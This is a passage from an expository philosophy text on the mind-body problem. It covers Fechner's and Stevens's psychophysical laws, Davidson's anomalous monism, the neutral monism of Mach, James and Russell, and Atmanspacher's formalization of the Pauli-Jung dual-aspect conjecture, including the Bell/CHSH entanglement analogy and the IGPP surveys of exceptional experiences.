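Gustav Fechner, a physicist at Leipzig, held a similar view and tried to quantify it. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), he compared mind and body to the two sides of a curve. Someone inside a circle sees only a concave line, and someone outside sees the same line as convex. In the same way, he thought, a person's mind is how that person appears from the inside, and the body is how the same person appears from the outside.

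Fechner also adapted a comparison from Leibniz, who had asked how two clocks could always agree. Leibniz suggested that one clock influences the other, that a workman keeps adjusting them, or that a craftsman made both perfectly. Fechner said Leibniz had missed the simplest answer, that there is only one clock.

Fechner would agree with Spinoza that there can be no zombies or bodiless minds, since he compared mind and body to the two sides of a curve, and a curve cannot have one side without the other. He also believed that plants and the earth itself have minds.

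Fechner's measurements started from a discovery by Ernst Weber, a colleague at Leipzig, that people notice an increase in a weight only when it reaches a roughly constant proportion of the weight they are already holding. If the proportion is 2%, someone holding 100 grams will notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding 200 grams will notice an increase only when it reaches 4 grams.

Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. If S is the strength of the sensation and I the intensity of the stimulus, then dS = c · dI/I, where c is a constant. Adding up the steps gives Fechner's law:

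S = c · ln(I / I₀)

Here I₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect. With steps of 2%, it takes about 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, because 1.02³⁵ is about 2. It takes another 35 to get from 200 to 400. So the second increase should feel as large as the first, although it adds twice as many grams.

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens challenged this in 1957. He asked people to give numbers to their sensations directly, whereas Fechner had added up just-noticeable steps. If they called one light 10, they were to call a light that looked twice as bright 20. The results fitted a power law, S = a · Iⁿ, with an exponent n of about 0.33 for brightness, 1.45 for heaviness and 3.5 for electric shock. Doubling the intensity therefore makes a light look about 1.3 times as bright, a weight feel about 2.7 times as heavy and a shock feel about 11 times as strong. Fechner's law cannot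 fit the shocks, because on a logarithmic curve each unit of intensity adds less sensation than the one before.

Weber's discovery is compatible with both laws. If each noticeable step adds a fixed *proportion* of the existing sensation, so that dS/S = n · dI/I, the same calculation gives Stevens's law instead of Fechner's. Stevens's evidence therefore depends on the numbers people gave, which critics say may partly reflect how people use numbers.

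### Why the law does not settle the question

Even a perfectly accurate law would not show whether Fechner was right about the inside and the outside, because identity theorists, double-aspect theorists and dualists would all expect the same curve. An identity theorist can say that the sensation is a brain process, and that the law describes how nerves convert a weight into that process. A double-aspect theorist can say that the process also has an inner side. A dualist can say that the process produces a separate sensation in accordance with a psychophysical law.

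Nobody could tell from a graph of two proportional quantities whether they are the same property. In an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and many philosophers take the two to be the same property. A metal's thermal and electrical conductivities are also proportional at a fixed temperature, but they are different properties linked by the Wiedemann–Franz law.

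Fechner knew that he was measuring only the relation between sensations and stimuli outside the body, which he called outer psychophysics. He hoped for an inner psychophysics that would relate sensations to brain activity. Neuroscientists can now study that relation directly, but a curve with brain activity on one axis is open to the same three interpretations. Measurements could still count against some theories. For example, if people's sensations changed while nothing changed in their brains, that would be strong evidence against identity theory.

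### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that mental events are physical *because* there are no strict laws linking the two. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal". Fechner's and Stevens's laws are not strict in this sense, since tiredness and distraction can change people's answers. Davidson had three premises:

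1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Whenever one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them.
3. No strict laws link mental kinds to physical kinds, or allow us to predict mental events.

Suppose the woman decides to put the pan down, and the decision causes her arm to move. Some strict law must cover these two events. There are no strict laws about decisions, so it must be a physical law, and the decision must have a physical description to fall under it. The decision is therefore a physical event. Davidson called his view anomalous monism because mental events, described as mental, do not fall under strict laws.

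Davidson's argument depends on a difference between causes and laws. One event causes another however we describe them, but laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. If a storm broke a bridge and everyone was gossiping about the storm on Tuesday, then the event everyone was gossiping about on Tuesday broke the bridge, although no law of nature is stated in terms of gossip. On Della Rocca's reading, Spinoza holds nearly the opposite view, that causal claims themselves depend on the description. Davidson can therefore say that the decision moved her arm, which Spinoza, on this reading, cannot say.

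Davidson defends the third premise by arguing that we attribute beliefs and desires to people partly by trying to make sense of them. If the woman holds on to a painfully hot pan, we might conclude that she doesn't think it is hot, or that she wants to keep the oil off a child. We choose the explanation that makes her most reasonable overall. Physicists do not ask whether an electron is being reasonable, so Davidson thinks we apply physical and mental concepts by different standards and that strict laws cannot connect them. This is plausible for beliefs, desires and decisions, but much less clearly true of pain, which people can feel whether or not it makes sense for them to.

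Davidson identifies particular mental events with particular physical events, but he doesn't identify kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. This decision is this brain event, but another decision of the same kind might be a very different brain event. To connect the two more closely, he added that mental properties supervene on physical ones. Jaegwon Kim pointed out that this might hold only within each possible world. In that case nobody in our world has a zombie twin, but there could be another world in which everybody is a zombie, and another in which every injured body is calm. All six cells in the lower two rows would be open. Davidson's argument also allows for a bodiless mind that never interacts with anything physical.

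The best-known objection is that mental properties no longer make any causal difference. Ted Honderich gave the example of some green French pears on a scale. Putting them there moves the pointer only because of their weight, and their colour and origin play no part. If only physical laws cover the woman's decision, it seems to move her arm only because of its physical properties. That it was a decision to put the pan down would be as irrelevant as the colour of the pears.

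Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that events cause other events, and that it is a mistake to ask which of their properties they do it "in virtue of". He added that mental properties do make a difference, because of supervenience. If the person had decided differently, something physical would have been different too, and so the effects might have been different.

The first part of this reply is hard to accept, since it makes sense to ask whether the pears' weight or their colour moved the pointer. Kim argued that the second part needs a stronger kind of supervenience than Davidson had claimed. Supervenience within a single world doesn't settle what would have happened if the woman had decided differently. If it holds across all possible worlds, then certain physical properties guarantee certain mental ones without exception, which looks very much like the strict laws Davidson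 denied. He could answer that the physical properties would be too complicated for anyone to state as a law. But his denial of such laws would then rest on how complicated brains are, and his argument about rationality was supposed to show that there could be no such laws at all.

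## Neutral monism: the same elements in two arrangements

Fechner was a mentor to Ernst Mach, a physicist who also studied the senses. Erik Banks (2010) explains in *Neutral monism reconsidered* that Mach came to think Fechner's talk of an inside and an outside kept the old division between mind and matter. Mach believed in a single kind of basic element, which makes up a mind when connected in one way and a physical thing when connected in another.

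William James and Bertrand Russell developed the idea, and Russell adopted the name "neutral monism", which his teacher James Ward seems to have coined. Spinoza believed in a single substance, but neutral monists believe in a great many elements. They are monists because they think all these basic elements are of one kind.

### A colour, a room and a star

In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), Mach counts colours, sounds, pressures, spaces and times as elements. A white ball, for example, turns yellow under a sodium lamp and red under a lithium lamp. Someone who studies how the colour changes with the lamp is doing physics. The ball also looks yellow to someone who has taken the drug santonin, and it disappears when they close their eyes. Someone who studies how the colour depends on the retina and nerves is doing psychology. Mach concludes that physicists and psychologists study the same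 elements and differ only in which connections they follow.

Mach thinks the self is also a group of elements. "I see green" means that green occurs together with certain other sensations and memories. He thinks that when a person dies, the elements stop occurring in that combination and nothing else ends.

James (1904), in *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?*, calls the basic stuff "pure experience" and takes as his example the room the reader is sitting in. Philosophers had long wondered how one room could be both in the world and in somebody's mind. James answers that it can be in both, just as one point can lie on two lines where they cross. One line is the reader's life, with the feelings and decisions that led up to this moment, and the other is the history of the house, with its carpentry, papering and heating. Different things are true of the room along each line. As part of the house, it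 may have been there for thirty years, and it would take an earthquake or a gang of men to destroy it. As part of the reader's life, it may be new, and the reader can end it by closing their eyes.

James accepted that people have thoughts, but denied that thoughts are made of a special stuff called consciousness. He said that the word "consciousness" stands for the function of knowing.

Russell criticised neutral monism for years before he accepted it in 1918. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he uses photographs of stars as an example to leave perceivers out. A photographic plate exposed on a clear night records many stars, so something connected with each star must be happening at the plate and at every place between the plate and the star. Russell calls these happenings "appearances", but he says they need not appear to anybody.

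Suppose three stars each appear at four places. The twelve appearances fit into a table with a row for each star and a column for each place. A row contains one star's appearances at all four places, and Russell says that this collection *is* the star. A column contains the view of the sky from one place. Each appearance belongs to one row and one column, just as James's room belongs to two histories.

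Even a photographic plate has a column, so a column alone isn't a mind. Russell therefore adds that a perception is an appearance at a place where there is a brain, that past experience affects it, and that it leaves memories behind.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five things that philosophers have meant when they call an element neutral:

1. It is in itself neither mental nor physical.
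2. It is part of something mental and also part of something physical.
3. It could be part of both.
4. Both psychological and physical laws apply to it.
5. It is in itself both mental and physical.

Some of these definitions also fit other theories. An ordinary physicalist thinks that an electron could be part of a stone or of a brain process that is a thought. If neutrality requires only that an element could belong to both mental and physical things, the physicalist's electrons are neutral. Gregory Landini interprets Russell in this way, and concludes that he was both a physicalist and a neutral monist. Elements that are in themselves both mental and physical are hard to distinguish from those of panpsychists or dual-aspect theorists, or from those of identity theorists if "mental" and "physical" are two names for one property. A theory whose elements are in themselves neither mental nor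 physical differs from all of these.

Russell explained the idea by comparing "mental" to "harmonious", a word that can describe several notes together but not a single note. Neutral monists sometimes call an element both physical and mental. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is best read as shorthand for saying that the element belongs to two groups, one physical and one mental.

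The "neither" definition does not describe the elements at all. It also depends on what "physical" means. If the word means "not mental", nothing could be neither mental nor physical.

### A model with six elements

Suppose the woman is looking at the hot pan that has just burnt her hand. The model below has only six elements.

| Element | Part of the pan? | Part of her mind? |
|---|---|---|
| The red of the handle | yes | yes |
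| The heat in the base | yes | no |
| The roughness of the underside | yes | no |
| The pain | no | yes |
| An image of the pan as it was yesterday | no | yes |
| A flash between two distant stars | no | no |

Six elements can form 2⁶ = 64 collections, counting the empty one. Only a few are of any interest, so a collection of elements isn't enough to make a pan or a mind. That also depends on how the elements affect one another. The first three elements make up a pan because they change together in ways a physicist could predict. For example, the handle will darken if the base stays hot long enough. The red, the pain and the image make up a mind because the red brings back the image and the pain distracts her from both. The flash and the image are also a collection, but they have no particular connection that makes them into a thing.

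The heat in the base shows that there can be elements nobody perceives, and a whole stone could consist of them. Neutral monists can therefore say that most physical things come with no conscious state, whereas Spinoza thought everything had a mind of some sort.

The image shows that some elements may belong only to a mind. James pointed out that a fire will consume a real room, but that people can imagine a fire in it without doing any damage. Likewise, an imagined pan heats nothing. Similarly, if the woman hallucinated a pan, the red would exist, but it would not be connected with any heat or underside, so there would be no pan. She would be mistaken about what the red was connected with.

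### From two kinds of law to one kind of event

In 1921, Russell said that sensations are neutral because both physical laws, such as gravitation, and psychological laws, such as the association of ideas, apply to them. He added that anything subject to only one kind of law is not neutral and may be called purely material or purely mental. He counted images as purely mental. In the model, the red would then be neutral, the heat in the base material and the image mental. Critics such as Walter Stace and David Bostock have concluded that this is a form of dualism.

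Russell could reply that images and sensations are alike in themselves and differ only in the laws that apply to them. That makes every element neutral in the sense of being neither mental nor physical, but not in the sense of obeying both kinds of law, and he used both senses in the same book. His position also depended on whether there are any precise laws with psychological causes, and he thought it was too early to say. If there are such laws and they do not follow from physics, he would have replaced a division between two kinds of thing with a division between two kinds of law, which is not obviously much of an improvement.

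In two 1927 books, Russell instead treated all the basic elements as events, each filling a small region of space and time. Hearing a tyre burst is an event, and so is whatever happens inside a rock. Matter consists of groups of events and is not something that events happen to. Physicists and psychologists describe different patterns among the same events, and the psychologists' patterns occur only in brains. The image of yesterday's pan is then an event in a brain, so it no longer needs its own category.

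Russell also changed his mind about where colours are. For Mach and James, the red that the woman sees is part of the pan. But people who look at a pan from different angles see different shapes, and it is hard to explain how one pan could have them all. Edwin Holt, an American neutral monist, accepted that nature is "a seething chaos of contradiction". Russell avoided this by saying that the red she sees is in her brain, at the end of a chain of events that began at the pan. On this view, the red belongs to both her mind and her brain but is not part of the pan. She must therefore infer what the pan is like, and Russell thought that physicists could tell her about its structure but almost nothing about its qualities. Russellian monists later built on this point.

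### Neutral monism on the grid

This change matters for whether conscious and physical states are separable. The woman's body is a third group of elements, and whether zombies are possible depends on whether her pain is in that group.

Mach thought that sensations depend on the nerves, but that scientists discover this dependence by observation, as they do the effect of a lamp on a ball. If the connection could have been different, the elements of her injured body could have occurred with calm or with no experience. Mach would probably have dismissed the question as metaphysics, but nothing in his theory seems to rule out any of the nine cells. So conscious and physical states could be separable even if they consisted of the same kind of element.

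| | If pain is outside the body's group | If pain is an event in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Injured body with no experience | possible under other laws | impossible, if the copy includes every event |
| Injured body with calm | possible under other laws | impossible, if the copy includes every event |
| Pain with no body | possible under other laws | possible, if such an event could occur without a brain around it |
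| Does every physical state come with a conscious state? | no | no |
| Does every possible conscious state have a physical state that goes with it? | only if the laws provide one | every actual one does, but others might not |

The second column holds only if the duplicate copies every event. A duplicate that preserved only the pattern physicists describe might consist of different events, and might then feel something different or nothing.

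The two versions also give different answers to the causal argument. If the pain is outside the body's group, it is unclear how it helps to move her hand. Mach remarked that the conservation of energy limits a physical process without fully determining its course, so something psychical might help to determine the outcome. This view is close to interactionism, and it conflicts with causal closure if the physical causes are sufficient. If the pain is one of the events in her brain, it can move her hand as any other brain event can.

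### Are the elements already mental?

The most common objection is that Mach, James and Russell all chose mental things as their elements. Sensations and experiences seem to be the clearest cases of the mental, so a world made of them would be mental. Critics who have made this objection include Lenin, A. J. Ayer, Karl Popper and Galen Strawson.

All three had a reply. People often think hearing a noise has two parts, the noise and a mental act of hearing it. Russell once believed he could find both by introspection, but in 1918 he decided he had only ever found one, which we can call either a noise or hearing a noise. If there is no mental act, only the noise or the patch of red remains. A patch of red isn't about anything and does not seem mental in itself, but it becomes a sensation when it is suitably connected with other elements.

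Mach wrote that "the world consists only of our sensations", which sounds less like neutral monism than phenomenalism, the view that physical objects are nothing more than patterns of sensations in people's minds. John Preston (2021) examines the evidence for both readings in *Phenomenalism, or Neutral Monism, in Mach's Analysis of Sensations?* He notes Mach's warning that elements are sensations only in so far as they depend on the body, and suggests that "our" means only that we have access to them.

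Preston finds the white ball more awkward, because under a yellow lamp it only looks yellow. Mach's argument works only if the ball is the same thing as the way it looks, which is what a phenomenalist would say. Preston defends Mach by arguing that something can depend on our eyes without being exclusively mental. He concludes that Mach was closer to neutral monism than to phenomenalism. He still has a doubt, because Mach also wrote that nothing would change if we regarded all the data as contents of consciousness or as completely physical.

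The strongest evidence against reading Mach as a phenomenalist would be a belief in elements that nobody senses. Banks thinks Mach had this belief, but Preston points out that Mach's remarks about such elements are nearly all in his notebooks. Preston also argues that such elements would make the theory no longer neutral, since they would have physical connections but no psychological ones. This is a problem if a neutral element must actually belong to both a mind and a thing. But if a neutral element is just one that is neither mental nor physical in itself, the heat in the base of the pan could be neutral even if nobody ever touched it.

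### Powers and information

Banks tries to avoid the objection by describing elements as powers, meaning qualities that are also ways of affecting other things. A stone contains powers that are nobody's sensations. When someone sees a green leaf, a large group of neurons is active, and each neuron has its own powers. Banks suggests that the group also has a power as a whole, and that green is the quality of this power. He therefore sees no need to attribute tiny sensations, or ingredients of sensations, to electrons.

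Chalmers had already objected to this sort of view. If the small parts of the brain determine everything that happens, and the green isn't made up of their qualities, then the green has no effects. Banks replies that laws about groups of states can contain information that laws about single states do not. For example, a particular brain state might have a probability of 1/2 of leading to another particular state, while states of its type lead to states of a second type with a probability of 9/10.

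This doesn't fully answer Chalmers. Suppose the first state leads to one member of the second type with probability 0.5 and to each of two others with probability 0.2. The probability that it leads to some member of that type is then 0.9, so the law about types may simply summarise what the particular states do. That summary is useful to scientists, but it doesn't show that the quality of the whole group causes anything.

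Banks admits that it does not seem possible for a cluster of signalling cells to look green, even from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty in his 2014 book, where he says that a single power is identical with both a sensation of blue and a group of electrical discharges, but that the sensation and the discharges are not identical with each other. Ordinarily, two things that are identical with a third are identical with each other. Banks also calls the sensation a type of physical event, which makes it hard to see what is neutral about it.

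In 1976 Kenneth Sayre proposed instead that the basic elements are states of information, in the sense used in the mathematical theory of communication. In that theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. The formula involves neither minds nor matter, so Sayre's elements avoid the suspicion that they are sensations under another name.

It is hard to explain how a world of people and pans could consist of something as abstract as information. If a woman is equally likely to be in pain or calm, finding out which gives us one bit, the same as finding out how a fair coin landed, so the amount of information doesn't distinguish a pain from a coin toss. Sayre could answer that the pattern formed by many informational states is what matters, but someone would still have to explain why a particular pattern is painful.

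### Can a group of elements feel anything?

Mach considered the objection that, even if the elements are neutral, sensations must belong to somebody. He replied that people who ask who experiences a group of sensations are falling back into the habit of treating the self as something we can't analyse. In his view, the self is built out of sensations, so there cannot already be a self that owns them. He agreed with the eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg that we should say "it thinks" in the way we say "it lightens".

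Chalmers objects that there is a gap between a quality and awareness of it, because no arrangement of red patches and other qualities makes it necessary that anybody is aware of them. Strawson argues more generally that experience can't come from anything completely without experience.

Neutral monists in the tradition of Mach, James and Russell think that a red patch produces awareness only when it stands in the right relations. On their view, to be aware of the red is for it to affect the other elements of one's mind in certain ways, such as by bringing back a memory or guiding a hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Russell's view before 1918 that awareness was a basic relation between a self and an object. The newer account replaces the self with a group of elements and the basic relation with a complicated set of causal relations. Perhaps anyone who found the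 old account helpful should find the new one helpful too.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody could imagine Russell's earlier relation holding without awareness, because that relation was awareness. But the zombie argument seems to apply to causal relations among neutral elements just as it applies to particles, so neutral monists may need the same replies as physicalists.

Pain is a harder case than colour. It isn't absurd to suppose that a patch of red exists on the back of a pan where nobody can see it, but, as Preston notes, there are no unfelt or unowned pains. If the pain in the model would hurt outside any mind, it is mental in itself and so isn't neutral. If it wouldn't hurt there, its painfulness must come from its relations to her memory, attention and movements. A functionalist would say much the same about relations among neurons.

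A neutral monist could answer that both the quality and the relations matter. The relations make the quality felt, and the quality explains why someone feels pain rather than an itch. This differs from functionalism, but it still relies on relations among things that feel nothing to produce a person who feels.

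## Dual-aspect monism as the splitting of an undivided whole

Some dual-aspect monists start with one undivided reality that splits into mind and matter, whereas neutral monists start with many elements and have to explain how an arrangement of them could feel anything. The best-developed modern version of this dual-aspect view comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychiatrist Carl Jung.

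### Pauli and Jung

Jung believed that all people share a collective unconscious, whose patterns, which he called archetypes, shape their dreams and myths. Atmanspacher (2018), in *Dual-Aspect Monism According to the Pauli-Jung Conjecture*, describes the letters about mind and matter that Pauli and Jung exchanged from June 1949 to February 1951. Jung was then drafting an essay on "synchronicity" for a book they published together in 1952.

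The essay was about coincidences. Two events are synchronistic if one happens in somebody's mind and the other outside it, they share a meaning, and it would be absurd to think that either directly caused the other. The psychologist Marc Wittmann (2024) gives the example of someone who is stuck on a problem and gets a call from a person they haven't heard from in years, who has exactly the skills needed.

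Pauli thought that becoming conscious of something unconscious changes what remains unconscious, much as measuring a quantum system changes it uncontrollably. In a 1948 letter, he argued that archetypes must lie beyond the distinction between the physical and the psychic. Mental images would be their psychic manifestations, and laws of nature their physical ones. Jung called the underlying reality the *unus mundus*, or "one world".

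Pauli and Jung stated this conjecture only in words. The physicist Atmanspacher has since formalized it, and in 2022 he and the philosopher Dean Rickles published a book about it, *Dual-Aspect Monism and the Deep Structure of Meaning*.

### From one state to two

Atmanspacher uses three state spaces, one for mental states, one for physical states and one for states of the neutral reality. A question with a limited number of answers partitions a state space into cells. For example, if the woman with the burnt hand rates her pain from 0 to 10, the scale divides her possible experiences into eleven cells. The finest partition gives every point its own cell, and the coarsest has a single cell containing everything. He represents the *unus mundus* by the coarsest partition.

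For Atmanspacher, being whole is always relative to a partition. The neutral space may have many cells, so that one archetype differs from another, but no partition of it separates a mental part from a physical part. He writes this as N ≠ M ⊗ P, which means that the neutral state N is not the product of a mental state M and a physical state P. When somebody becomes conscious of something or observes something physical, the neutral state splits:

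N → M ⊗ P

So the woman's pain and the state of her injured body would both come from one neutral state. They would match because they share an origin, and neither would cause the other. Atmanspacher adds that the split changes the neutral reality itself, as Pauli thought.

### A state that does not factorise

Quantum entanglement is the model for this splitting. If two systems each give 0 or 1 when measured, their joint state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each pair of results.

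| | Second system gives 0 | Second system gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First system gives 0** | a | b |
| **First system gives 1** | c | d |

If the amplitudes are real numbers, the square of each is the probability of its pair of answers. Suppose the first system has its own state, with amplitudes p and q, and the second has its own, with amplitudes r and s. Then a = pr, b = ps, c = qr and d = qs. Both ad and bc equal pqrs, so a joint state is a product only if ad = bc. For example, if a, b, c and d are all 1/2, then ad = bc = 1/4, and the state is a product.

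In a Bell state, a and d are 1/√2, and b and c are 0. Then ad = 1/2 and bc = 0, so the state is not a product. When measured, both systems give 0 half the time and both give 1 the other half. Although the pair has a definite state, neither system has one of its own.

Matching answers alone are not mysterious. If someone puts each of a pair of gloves in a separate box, opening one box reveals what is in the other. John Bell showed in 1964 how to rule out this kind of explanation. In a later version of his test, physicists measure the first particle in one of two directions and the second in one of two others. Suppose the particles carry fixed answers of +1 or −1 for every direction, which we can call A and A′ for the first particle and B and B′ for the second. For each pair of particles,

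A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′) = +2 or −2

because one bracket is always 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2. Now suppose the particles are in a Bell state, with directions of 0° and 90° for the first and 45° and 135° for the second. Quantum theory predicts averages of about 0.71 for AB, −0.71 for AB′, 0.71 for A′B and 0.71 for A′B′. The total is about 2.83, and many experiments have confirmed that it exceeds 2. So the particles cannot be like gloves, at least if neither can influence the other.

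### How far the analogy goes

Entanglement shows that a whole can have a definite state when its parts do not. It also shows that measurements of the parts can match after the whole splits, without any signal between them and without either result having been fixed in advance. Atmanspacher wants the same to be true of mind and matter. He calls the comparison a "pull-back metaphor", which uses a well-understood subject to explore a poorly understood one.

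However, the table of amplitudes requires two systems. Atmanspacher says that the neutral space has no mental or physical subspaces, so a neutral state has no such table. The neutral state is therefore only trivially not a product of a mental and a physical state. The Bell state's failure to factorise is informative because the pair's state space also contains product states.

Atmanspacher also argues that the neutral state cannot be an ordinary common cause that fixes the mental and physical states in advance, because it is not a product of a mental state and a physical state. For particles, the evidence against such a cause is a CHSH correlation value of about 2.83, above the limit of 2 that such causes allow. No corresponding measurements exist for minds and bodies, so we have no comparable reason to rule out a common cause there.

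Dual-aspect monism has no law for how the undivided whole splits. Quantum theory gives the probability of each measurement result, but Atmanspacher admits that he has no detailed account of how a neutral state becomes a mental and a physical one. The physicists David Bohm and Basil Hiley derived some of the structures of quantum theory from a more abstract algebra, which Atmanspacher takes to be neutral. Nobody has derived the structures of the mental in the same way. The closest attempt may be by Hans Primas, who described the flowing time of experience and the time of physics as entangled products of a timeless reality.

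In *A Metaphysical Theory Connecting Mind, Matter, and Meaning*, a review of the 2022 book, the parapsychologist Dean Radin asks why an undivided whole would split at all if there are no causes in it. He thinks the book's answer is "meaning", which it does not define clearly. *Best Way Forward or Unnecessary Detour*, a review that favours idealism, compares the splitting to Leibniz's pre-established harmony, in which mind and body agree like two perfectly made clocks. Mental and physical states are then guaranteed to match, but we don't learn how.

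*The Pauli–Jung Conjecture and Its Relatives* (Atmanspacher, 2020) also connects mind and matter by meaning instead of statistics. A correlation between particles appears only over many pairs, so a single pair that both give 0 does not show one. On this account, links between mind and matter do not have to be reproducible in this way, because one side means the other. The idealist reviewer objects that meanings are mental, so this puts something mental into the supposedly neutral reality. Atmanspacher replies that meaning is a relation and should not be treated as an item in one person's mind.

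The evidence that similar mathematics applies to mind and matter is better than the evidence that both split from an undivided whole. Swapping two questions in a survey can change people's answers, much as swapping two quantum measurements can change the results. Quantum-style models describe these survey effects well, often with fewer adjustable parameters than competing models. But order also matters when people put on socks and shoes, so the similar mathematics doesn't show that mind and matter have a common origin.

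### Dual-aspect monism on the grid

Physicists call product states "separable", but this is a different matter from whether any conscious state could occur with any physical state. Let the first system's 0 stand for pain and its 1 for calm, and let the second system's 0 stand for an injured body and its 1 for a resting body. The Bell state then gives only the ordinary pairings, pain with injury and calm with rest. Another state in the same space, with b and c equal to 1/√2 and a and d equal to 0, doesn't factorise either, but it gives only the inverted pairings, pain with rest and calm with injury. So the fact that a state doesn't factorise doesn't determine which pairings are possible.

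Atmanspacher says that in the splitting, a neutral state can pass into the mental domain, the physical domain or both, and that this state limits the outcome without determining it.

| | No experience | Pain | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No body** | the neutral reality before it splits | possible if it can split into a mind alone | possible if it can split into a mind alone |
| **Injured body** | possible if it can split into a body alone | the ordinary case | not clearly excluded |
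| **Resting body** | possible if it can split into a body alone | not clearly excluded | the ordinary case |

These answers are tentative because Atmanspacher describes how things are, not what would be possible under other laws. Even if a neutral state sometimes becomes only physical, a zombie would require the complete state of a waking, wincing body to arise without experience. Pauli seems to have held a stricter view, since he wrote in his 1948 letter that each law of nature should have an inner counterpart, and vice versa. If every split produced both a mental and a physical side, there would be no zombies or bodiless minds, much as in Spinoza's theory.

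In Atmanspacher's version, a stone's states need not come with any conscious state, and a conscious state need not have a physical counterpart. He also thinks that one mental state can go with several brain states, and one brain state with several mental states. He cites a review of brain scans in which one task activated different areas and one area was active in different tasks. These findings do not show that one complete physical state can go with several experiences, because two brains with the same active area can differ in many other ways.

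### Splitting and assembling

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness*, Atmanspacher calls theories like Russell's compositional and theories like Pauli and Jung's decompositional. In a compositional theory, facts about the elements and their arrangement should account for both minds and bodies. In a decompositional theory, the whole comes first and has no parts of the relevant kind, so nobody could reduce the mental or the physical to it by listing its parts.

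Atmanspacher considers it a major advantage of splitting that it avoids the combination problem, which is how small minds could combine into a larger one. Panpsychists face this problem if they think that particles have experiences and that these add up to a person's. If a person's pain instead comes from splitting an undivided whole, nobody needs to explain how tiny experiences combine to form it.

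This is an advantage over panpsychism, but less clearly over neutral monism, because Mach's and Russell's elements are not small minds either. Both kinds of neutral theory must explain how something that feels nothing gives rise to something that feels. *Best Way Forward or Unnecessary Detour* argues that splitting makes matters worse, because it leaves two hard problems, how the neutral reality produces minds and how it produces matter. A decompositional theory must also explain why one whole yields many separate people, so that the woman feels her burn and her neighbour does not. Philosophers who start from one cosmic mind face a similar difficulty.

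### Does the pain move her hand?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Pauli–Jung conjecture respects causal closure because mind and matter do not act on each other. The idealist reviewer finds this lack of interaction hard to believe. Under the conjecture, your decision to raise your arm does not cause it to go up, and a blow on the head does not cause the confusion that follows. The decision and the movement are two results of the same split. The reviewer also asks how often these splits happen and what keeps them coordinated.

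The back-reaction makes the position less clear. Pauli and Jung thought that mind and matter could influence each other indirectly, through the neutral reality. Suppose the woman suddenly understands why she is grieving, and this changes the neutral state, which then produces a physical event that would not otherwise have happened. The earlier physical events were then not enough to produce it, and causal closure fails. If the back-reaction never makes such a difference, closure holds, but the mind does not influence the body even indirectly.

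### Reports of exceptional experiences

Atmanspacher and the psychologist Wolfgang Fach distinguish two kinds of correlation between mind and matter. Structural correlations, such as the one between stress and blood pressure, are stable and reproducible. Induced correlations depart from this baseline. Mind and matter seem more closely connected than usual in coincidence phenomena, such as striking synchronicities, and less closely connected in dissociation phenomena, such as out-of-body experiences.

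The evidence comes mainly from a counselling service at the Institute for Frontier Areas of Psychology and Mental Health (IGPP) in Freiburg, which advises people who have had experiences they cannot explain. *A comparative study of exceptional experiences of clients seeking advice* (Fach, Atmanspacher and colleagues, 2013) reports that 1,649 people contacted the service between 1996 and 2006. Counsellors had recorded 1,465 of these cases in enough detail for a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items tend to occur together. The analysis produced six patterns, which the researchers grouped into four classes.

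| Pattern | Class | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poltergeists and apparitions | external | 32% |
| Extrasensory perception | coincidence | 25% |
| Inner voices and influences | internal | 23% |
| Felt presences and nightmares | dissociation | 9% |
| Meaningful coincidences | coincidence | 6% |
| Automatic behaviour and mediumship | dissociation | 5% |

The researchers then wrote a questionnaire with eight items per class, each rated from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). They gave it to 176 former clients. Two recruiting agencies also emailed 5,000 Swiss people chosen to resemble the general population, and 1,580 replied. The researchers analysed 1,352 people after leaving out those with few or no such experiences.

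In both groups, most items fell into the four expected classes. The average rating was 0.99 among the clients and 0.63 in the Swiss group, where common experiences included déjà vu and the feeling that someone was present. These results are good evidence that unusual experiences are widespread and that people who seek help have more of them.

They are weaker evidence for the four classes. The questionnaire grouped the items by class and explained each group, which may have encouraged people to answer the items in a group alike. Fach and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because a less restricted analysis of the clients' answers split each class into two. But those splits still followed the questionnaire's groupings. Among the clients, five of the eight dissociation items also fitted other classes, some better than their own.

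Even if the classes fit perfectly, this would not support a neutral reality, because a physicalist could accept the whole scheme. The researchers derived the classes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory that people have a mental model of themselves and another of the world. An odd experience can concern the self, the world, or too much or too little connection between the two. IGPP's *Exceptional Experiences and Altered States of Consciousness* notes that researchers can use this scheme without deciding whether the experiences are real.

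### Why the reports cannot show a link without a cause

To show that a mental event and a physical event are correlated without either causing the other, researchers would need an independent record of both, an estimate of how often they would coincide by chance, and a way to rule out ordinary causes. By design, the questionnaires do not establish whether the reported events happened. As Radin points out, such reports provide evidence only about the mental side.

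Chance alone should produce many remarkable stories. If a certain kind of coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a given person on a given day, it would happen about 80 times a day, or 29,000 times a year, in a country of 80 million people. People remember the phone call that came at the right moment and forget the thousands that did not, and only people with a story to tell contact a counselling service.

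In a further study, Thomas Wyss asked people from the Swiss population to look for meaningful objects in images, some of which were random patterns of dots. Only those prone to coincidence experiences reported significantly many objects that were not there. Atmanspacher treats this as impressive support for the classification, and it does suggest that the coincidence class reflects a real difference between people. But we would also expect this result if these people tend to see connections where there are none, which could explain their coincidence experiences.

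Atmanspacher replies that it is a category mistake to dismiss an experience as a hallucination because it conflicts with physics, since experiences that link mind and matter do not belong to physics alone. This may be a good reason to study the reports without assuming they are false, but it does not show that any are true.

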